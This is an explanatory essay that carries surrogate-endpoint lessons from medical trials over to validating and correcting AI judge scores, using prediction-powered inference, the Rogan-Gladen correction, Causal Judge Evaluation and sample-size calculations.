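Across all patients, the drug raises the share with a controlled rhythm by 62 percentage points, and controlling the rhythm raises survival by 30 points. But the drug improves rhythm only in the second type of patient, who would probably survive anyway. Among 1,000 patients, it saves about seven of the second type and kills about 56 of the first, for whom a controlled rhythm is vital. Neither average shows this harm, because it depends on which patients the drug affects.

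### Comparing effects across trials

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by treating whole trials as their data points. In a method that Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, helped to develop, they collect trials that measured both the surrogate and the outcome. For each trial i, they estimate the treatment's effect on the surrogate (αᵢ) and on the outcome (βᵢ), and then fit a line:

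βᵢ = a + b × αᵢ + error.

If the points lie close to the line, a treatment's effect on the surrogate in a new trial predicts its effect on the outcome well. This *trial-level* relationship can be weak even when the *individual-level* relationship, between a patient's surrogate and that patient's outcome, is strong.

Fleming and DeMets describe a surrogate that did badly by this standard, the CD4 count in people with HIV. People with fewer of these immune cells tend to become ill sooner. Treatment significantly improved the count in seven of the eight trials where it slowed progression to AIDS or death, and in six of the eight where it didn't. So treatment slowed progression in only seven of the 13 trials where it improved the count (54%), compared with eight of all 16 trials (50%).

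A surrogate that is right on average may still be wrong about the next treatment. Hughes, Thiébaut and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers*, measure a treatment's effect as the chance that a random treated patient does better than a random untreated one, so 0.5 means no effect. They then subtract the effect on the surrogate from the effect on the outcome. For a new trial, the range of likely differences is

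μ ± q × √(s² + τ²),

where μ is the average difference in past trials, s is the uncertainty in that average, τ is how much the true difference varies between trials, and q is a multiplier that depends on the number of trials.

Suppose ten trials give μ = 0.02, s = 0.02 and τ = 0.08, with q = 2.26 for a 95% range. The difference in a new trial could be anywhere from −0.17 to 0.21, even though the average difference is between −0.03 and 0.07, close enough to zero to make the surrogate look excellent. If a new drug scores 0.60 on the surrogate, its effect on the outcome could be anywhere from 0.43, which would mean that it does harm, to 0.81. More trials would reduce s but not τ.

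Even this range assumes that the new treatment resembles the old ones. Statins lower cholesterol and reduce heart attacks and deaths. Hormone replacement therapy with oestrogen and progestin lowers cholesterol too, but a large randomised trial found that it increased heart problems. *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* suggests that the hormones may make blood more likely to clot in the arteries of the heart, an effect that statin trials could not have revealed.

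### A surrogate that held up

Bone density has both failed and succeeded as a surrogate. Fleming and DeMets describe a four-year trial in which doctors gave sodium fluoride or a placebo to 202 women with osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones. Fluoride increased the density of the women's lower spines by 35%. But the treated women had 163 new spinal fractures, compared with 136 in the placebo group, and 72 other fractures, compared with 24. The researchers concluded that fluoride had made the bones denser but more brittle.

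Bone density has been a much better proxy for judging osteoporosis treatments. The SABRE project analysed 52 randomised trials of these treatments, according to the University of Sheffield's *Breakthrough set to accelerate osteoporosis drug development*. Treatments that increased hip bone density more also tended to prevent more fractures. *Treatment-Related Changes in Total Hip Bone Mineral Density Are Applicable to Trials* (2025) extends the result to drugs that work in different ways. It also estimates a *surrogate threshold effect*, the smallest gain in density over the comparison group from which researchers can confidently predict fewer fractures. A tiny gain isn't enough, because the link between density and fractures is imperfect.

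On 19 December 2025 the FDA accepted hip bone density as a surrogate in trials for postmenopausal women with osteoporosis who are at risk of fractures. Drug companies can now run smaller and shorter trials, because they don't have to wait for enough patients to break a bone. The decision came 12 years after SABRE began. Institute for Progress' *Proxy Praxis* reports that no other surrogate had fully qualified through the same FDA programme. Researchers would still have reason to count fractures when testing a drug that changes bone in an unfamiliar way, as fluoride did.

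### From patients to AI outputs

Developers usually validate a model judge by checking that its verdicts on single outputs match people's. That doesn't establish that a change which raises the judge's score will also improve the outcome. The invented drug example can be adapted to a support agent, with the old and new versions as the placebo and drug groups, and replies that the judge rejects as the extra beats. In both versions, customers who get rejected replies are worse off than those who don't, so the judge looks accurate. Yet the new version, with far fewer rejections, leaves more customers with an unsolved problem.

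To find out whether higher scores lead to better outcomes, a developer has to make several changes and measure how each affects both scores and outcomes. Nubank's comparison of ten versions of its card-delivery agent was a small test of this kind. The changes also need to resemble the ones the developer plans to make next. A judge whose scores correctly predicted the benefit of new tools may be wrong about an agent trained to raise those scores, just as cholesterol was a good guide to the effects of statins but not to those of hormones.

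## Correcting a cheap score with a small sample of real outcomes

A company that can't follow up with every customer can usually follow up with a few hundred. Comparing their outcomes with the judge's scores shows how far off the scores are, and the company can use that difference to correct the scores for everyone else.

Suppose a judge gives 10,000 support conversations scores between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.72. The company picks 500 of them at random and finds out whether the agent solved each customer's problem. The judge's average for these 500 is 0.70, but the agent solved only 58% of the problems, so the scores are 0.12 too high on average. Subtracting 0.12 from 0.72 gives a corrected estimate of 0.60.

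A *residual* is the difference between an outcome and its score. If the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.4, a sample of 500 adds a standard error of 0.4/√500, or about 0.018. The true success rate is then probably between 0.565 and 0.635. Without the judge, the company would estimate 0.58 with a standard error of 0.022. It would have to follow up about 260 more customers, 760 in total, to match the precision of the corrected estimate.

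Collecting more scores would not remove the bias. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) gives the example of a question-answering system that is right 73.3% of the time. An estimate of that accuracy from 100 human labels has a margin of error of about nine points. Using an automated judge to label 5,000 answers reduces the margin to about one point, but if the judge accepts 70% of answers on average, the estimate will center on 70% instead of 73.3%.

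*Prediction-powered inference* combines a judge's scores on a large sample with real outcomes on a small one. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the basic estimate as the judge's mean score on the large sample plus the mean residual (real outcome minus judge's score) on the small one.

### Pass/fail judges

Rogan and Gladen published a different correction in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for model judges. It solves Lee and colleagues' formula for the true success rate θ, where q₁ is the share of good outputs that the judge accepts and q₀ the share of bad ones that it rejects:

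θ = (reported success + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

System A, from the first section's example, had a reported success rate of 50%, with q₁ = 0.95 and q₀ = 0.80. The formula gives 0.30/0.75 = 40%, which is the true success rate.

The denominator is *Youden's J*, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts good and bad outputs equally often. Dividing by J magnifies any error in the reported rate, so an error of one point becomes 1.3 points when J is 0.75 and ten points when J is 0.1.

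The correction can therefore be less precise than ignoring the judge and averaging the human labels. Lee and colleagues work out when this happens, assuming that the judge can score unlimited outputs. A judge that is equally good at recognising good and bad outputs has to be right at least 85% of the time to help. If it is right 90% of the time, it helps only when the true success rate is between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on people's preferences between chatbots was accurate enough to help, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

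### Reusing a correction on another system

Labels are expensive, so a company may want to measure the judge's errors on one system and apply the correction to the next. Both methods can then fail. The table applies them to the first section's examples, using labels from system A's harder work:

| | True success | Reported success | After subtracting A's 10-point error | After Rogan and Gladen's correction |
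|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A, harder work | 40% | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| System A, easier work | 80% | 80% | 70% | 80% |
| System B, harder work | 38% | 60.9% | 50.9% | 54.5% |

On the easier work, the judge's mistakes cancel out, so subtracting ten points makes the score too low. Rogan and Gladen's correction still works because the error rates haven't changed. But the judge accepts 40% of system B's bad outputs, compared with 20% of A's, and neither method can correct for that difference using only A's labels. Rogan and Gladen's correction widens B's false lead over A from 11 points to 14.5.

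One formula covers both methods. Let y be the average outcome in the labelled sample, s the judge's average score in that sample and S its average score on the outputs to be evaluated. Then

estimate = y + λ × (S − s).

Setting λ to 1 gives the simple correction. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that setting λ to 1/J gives Rogan and Gladen's correction. If the labels come from the system under evaluation, a version called PPI++ uses the λ that makes the estimate most precise. When the judge is useless, that λ is close to zero and the estimate depends almost entirely on the labels.

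Fiedler found a reversal like system B's in real data. Gemma 3 12B's accuracy on a set of biology questions was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's, but the judge, Mistral Large, scored Gemma 12.7 points lower. Applying Rogan and Gladen's correction with one set of labels for both models widened Gemma's apparent deficit to 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's.

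With separate labels for each model, PPI++ put Gemma ahead by 14.9 points, but the interval still excluded the true difference. On mathematics questions, the judge's J was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, a difference that chance could explain. Gemma was actually 0.3 points ahead, yet the shared correction put it 8.9 points behind, again with an interval that excluded a tie. Fiedler therefore recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them, but treats these figures only as warnings, because a shared correction can be unsafe even when the difference is small.

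A correction estimated from conversations on one subject can also fail on another. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) compared people's scores with GPT-4.1's. On safety around irreversible actions, people's scores were 5.5 times the model's for telecoms calls but 1.4 times for retail calls. Multiplying the model's retail score of about 0.47 by the telecoms factor would give 2.6, but the maximum score is 1.

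### Causal Judge Evaluation

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, propose a procedure that tests whether a correction still works before relying on it:

1. Obtain the expensive outcome for a random sample of the current system's outputs, typically 5% to 25% of them.
2. Fit a map from the judge's score to the expected outcome that never falls as the score rises. If the average outcomes at scores of 6, 7 and 8 are 0.50, 0.62 and 0.58, each from the same number of outputs, the map gives 0.50, 0.60 and 0.60.
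3. Run each new system on the same prompts, score its replies, convert the scores with the map and take the average.
4. Obtain the outcome for 50 to 200 of each new system's outputs and test whether the mean residual is zero. If it isn't, refit the map with that system's labels or make no claim about how good the system is in absolute terms.

The map can change how two systems rank, even though it can't put a lower-scoring output above a higher-scoring one. Suppose system A always scores 7, while half of system B's outputs score 4 and half score 10. Both average 7. If the map converts 4, 7 and 10 to 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9, A averages 0.80 and B averages 0.55.

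A second version of the map also accounts for reply length, because judges often give long replies higher scores than they deserve.

The idea comes from the *surrogate index*, which the economist Susan Athey and colleagues proposed in 2019 for estimating long-term effects. Researchers use one dataset to learn how short-term measures predict a long-term outcome, then apply that prediction to an experiment that has only the short-term measures. A bank could learn from past customers how early payments and repeat contacts predict repayment after a year, then use that prediction to compare two new debt-management agents after a month. It would have to assume that the prediction also holds for the new agents' customers.

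Landesberg and Narayan use some labels to test that assumption. Their method requires the residuals to average zero for each new system, which is a weaker condition than Prentice's criterion for surrogate endpoints.

### The trial

Landesberg and Narayan tried the procedure on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous models. They compared five systems: Llama 3.3 70B, a second run of the same model, the same model with different instructions, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a system that gave deliberately unhelpful replies. GPT-4.1-nano was the judge. GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much, supplied the scores they treated as true outcomes.

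With 5% of the prompts labelled, or about 250 labels, the procedure ranked 99% of pairs of systems correctly. The average across all the settings tested, with different numbers of prompts and labels, was 94%. The raw judge ranked 91% correctly and the map without reply length 92%, so most of the improvement came from adjusting for length.

Five systems make only ten pairs, and four of those include the unhelpful system. The percentages are averages over repeated samples from the same ten pairs, so they are not evidence that the procedure would order 99% of new pairs correctly.

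The correction made a much bigger difference to the estimates of each system's quality. Landesberg and Narayan calculated 95% confidence intervals from the raw scores in 50 repeated samples, and none contained the true value. The raw scores were typically off by about 0.08, while the usual standard error for 1,000 prompts was about 0.005, so the intervals were too narrow to cover the error.

Using the map corrected most of the bias, but intervals computed as if the map were exact contained the true value only 15% to 52% of the time. Refitting the map on 2,000 random resamples of the data and adding the mean residual raised coverage to about 95%. These figures exclude the unhelpful system.

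The test in step 4 clearly identified the unhelpful system. Its mean residual was −0.31, so the map's predictions were 0.31 too high on average. The map was fitted to ordinary replies, and the judge scored deliberately bad replies too generously. The system still ranked last, correctly, but its estimated quality was far too high. The other three new systems passed.

A separate experiment with short programs gave a less extreme result. GPT-4o-mini judged programs it had written itself, with passing their tests as the outcome, and the mean residual was −0.065. A company that has a model judge its own work therefore needs to test the residuals even when nobody is trying to produce bad outputs.

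### Why old replies couldn't replace new ones

Landesberg and Narayan also tried to evaluate the new systems without using any of their replies. This approach, called *off-policy evaluation*, uses the old system's replies and gives more weight to those the new system is more likely to write. A reply counts twice if the new system is twice as likely as the old one to write it.

The weights become extreme because a reply's probability is the product of the probabilities of its *tokens*, the words or parts of words that a model writes one at a time. If the new system is 10% more likely to choose each of a reply's 200 tokens, the weight is 1.1²⁰⁰, or about 190 million. The average then depends mostly on a few such replies. For the three systems that differed from the original, the old replies gave only as much information as a sample less than 1% as large. Reweighting put only 38% of pairs in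 the right order, which is worse than guessing.

The researchers then made the weights more even. The effective sample size was now more than 80% of the number of old replies, but still only 47% of pairs were ordered correctly. When the weights are nearly equal, the estimate for every new system is close to the old system's average, so the estimates reveal little about which system is better.

Weighting can't supply outcomes for replies the old system never wrote. Depending on the new system, only 19% to 49% of the old system's replies fell within the range that covered 90% of the new system's replies. The probabilities were also unreliable. The second run of the same model should have given every reply equal weight, but the weights were so uneven that the effective sample size was only 26% of the number of replies. Landesberg and Narayan couldn't separate the effects of the two problems.

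They recommend generating new replies, which is easy for single questions but harder for a support agent, because the customer's second message depends on the agent's first reply. A company would need real customers or a user simulator to continue the conversation, and a simulator would introduce its own errors.

### GPT-5 in place of the outcome

The trial shows that a cheap model's scores can predict an expensive model's scores, but not that they can predict whether a customer's problem stays solved. The judge and GPT-5 both came from OpenAI and may make some of the same mistakes, which would make the prediction look better than it is. Landesberg and Narayan expect companies to use human raters or business results instead, but their paper doesn't cover how to choose the outcome.

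The experiment with short programs used an outcome that didn't come from a model. When at least 10% of the programs were labelled, the correction reduced the error by 32% to 84% for the systems that passed the residual test. A large reduction was easier here because the judge was very poor at recognising correct code (J = 0.05).

*Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) compared 17 ways of converting AI judges' scores to match human ratings, using four judges and five datasets. Fourteen of the methods brought the scores significantly closer to the human ones, but the rank correlation between the two stayed at 0.49. Conversion can correct for a judge's strictness, but it doesn't make the judge better at ranking replies.

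*Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2026) used 32 conversations between people as a common reference for adjusting judges' scores, then applied the adjustment to 200 phone conversations about booking or changing flights, most of them with an AI agent. The adjustment made the judges' scores much more similar. For scores on whether the agent had completed the task, the average distance between two judges' sets of scores fell from 2.31 to 0.84 with the recommended method, and to 0.30 with another.

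But the judges still couldn't reliably tell which agent had done better. When they compared two conversations, the best judge agreed with the human majority 64.7% of the time, slightly less than always choosing the shorter conversation, which agreed 65.0% of the time. Individual people agreed with the majority of the others 84.2% of the time. Züfle and colleagues say the adjustment transferred to the new conversations. That is true of the scale of the scores, but they did not test whether the adjusted scores matched human scores on those conversations.

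If a score contains no information about the outcome, a map can't add any. For the human panel's satisfaction ratings in *GAUGE*, the map would be almost flat, predicting a success rate of about 43% for every conversation.

### Errors that the test misses

A large residual such as −0.31 is easy to detect. With a residual standard deviation of 0.4, a sample of 50 labels will usually detect a bias of 0.16 or more, and 200 labels a bias of 0.08 or more. If the map overestimates a new system by 0.03, a test with 200 labels will detect the bias less than one time in five, yet a bias of that size can reverse the order of two systems that differ by two points. A system that passes still needs an interval around its mean residual, because passing can't show that the residual is zero.

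Errors in different groups can also cancel. Suppose 80% of a company's conversations are routine questions and 20% are billing disputes. If the map underestimates success by 0.05 on routine questions and overestimates it by 0.20 on disputes, the mean residual is zero, and the company would think its agent handles disputes far better than it does. If disputes later rose to 40% of conversations, the overall estimate would be 0.05 too high, even though neither the judge nor the agent had changed.

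Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking the residuals separately for customer groups and for each tenth of the score range, which takes more labels. A random sample of 200 conversations would include about 40 disputes, enough to reveal an error of 0.20 but probably not one of 0.10. The company could label extra disputes and give each one less weight in the overall average.

Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, divide the outputs into such groups in advance, correct the judge's scores within each group and then combine the results. Their method gives narrower confidence intervals when the judge is more accurate on some groups than on others.

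### Customers who volunteer their outcome

All these calculations are valid only if the company chose the labelled conversations at random. Surveys and complaints don't meet that condition, because customers decide whether to respond. Suppose an agent solves 5,000 of 10,000 problems, and 300 customers with solved problems and 200 with unsolved ones report the result. The success rate among respondents is then 60%. If the judge's average score is the same for respondents as for everyone else, the corrected estimate is also 60%, ten points too high. Its standard error would still be about 0.02, which wouldn't alert the company to the bias.

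Landesberg and Narayan measured the effect of an unrepresentative sample, using people's preferences between two replies. One side won about 51% of all comparisons. When it won only 30% of the labelled ones, their estimates were 0.14 too low. Rogan and Gladen's correction stayed almost exactly right, though its intervals were about nine times as wide when the labelled sample was representative. Its advantage depends on the judge having the same error rates in both samples. If the judge more often scores conversations wrongly for the customers who respond, this correction fails too.

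A safer approach is to choose conversations at random before knowing who will respond, and then find each outcome from account records, delivery data or a phone call. The company can sample some kinds of conversation more heavily than others, as long as it knows each conversation's chance of being chosen and weights the outcomes accordingly. It can't do this with customers who volunteer a response, because it doesn't know how likely each one was to respond.

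### How many outcomes a team needs

Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, calculate how much labelling a judge saves when a team compares two systems on the same tasks. For each task, they take the difference between the two systems' outcomes and the difference between their judge scores. If the correlation between these differences is r, and the judge scores many more tasks than people label, the judge saves a fraction r² of the labels, which is only a quarter when r is 0.5.

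Combining this with the usual formula for sample size, the number of tasks that a team has to label is about

n = 7.85 × v × (1 − r²) / Δ²,

where Δ is the true difference between the systems and v is the variance of the difference in outcomes. The 7.85 gives the team an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. If two agents get different pass/fail results on 30% of tasks, v is about 0.30:

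| True difference | No judge | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 240 tasks | 180 | 85 |
| 5 points | 940 | 710 | 340 |
| 2 points | 5,900 | 4,400 | 2,100 |

Each task needs two outcomes, one for each agent. With 200 outcomes in total and a correlation of 0.5, the team could reliably detect only differences of about 13 points or more. Similarly, in one of Lee and colleagues' examples for a single system, a team needs about 200 labels to get an interval less than ten points wide.

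The correlation between scores and outcomes, r, is also likely to be lower for similar systems, because much of the difference between their scores is noise. A judge that predicts outcomes well across a wide range of agents may do little to reduce the number of real outcomes a team needs when it compares two versions of the same agent. The team can estimate r from a pilot sample, using versions about as similar as the ones it wants to compare.

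With live customers, the comparison takes even more outcomes, because each customer normally deals with only one agent. If both agents solve about 60% of problems, detecting a difference of two percentage points would take about 9,400 outcomes per agent without a judge, and about 7,100 with a judge whose scores had a correlation of 0.5 with the outcomes.

Landesberg and Narayan found that, for a fixed number of labels, scoring more outputs works better, even though a smaller share of them is labelled. But when labels are scarce, most of the uncertainty comes from the correction itself, and extra judge scores soon stop helping. A team that can follow up only 200 customers can catch an agent whose score is badly wrong, but it should treat a two-point difference as undecided.
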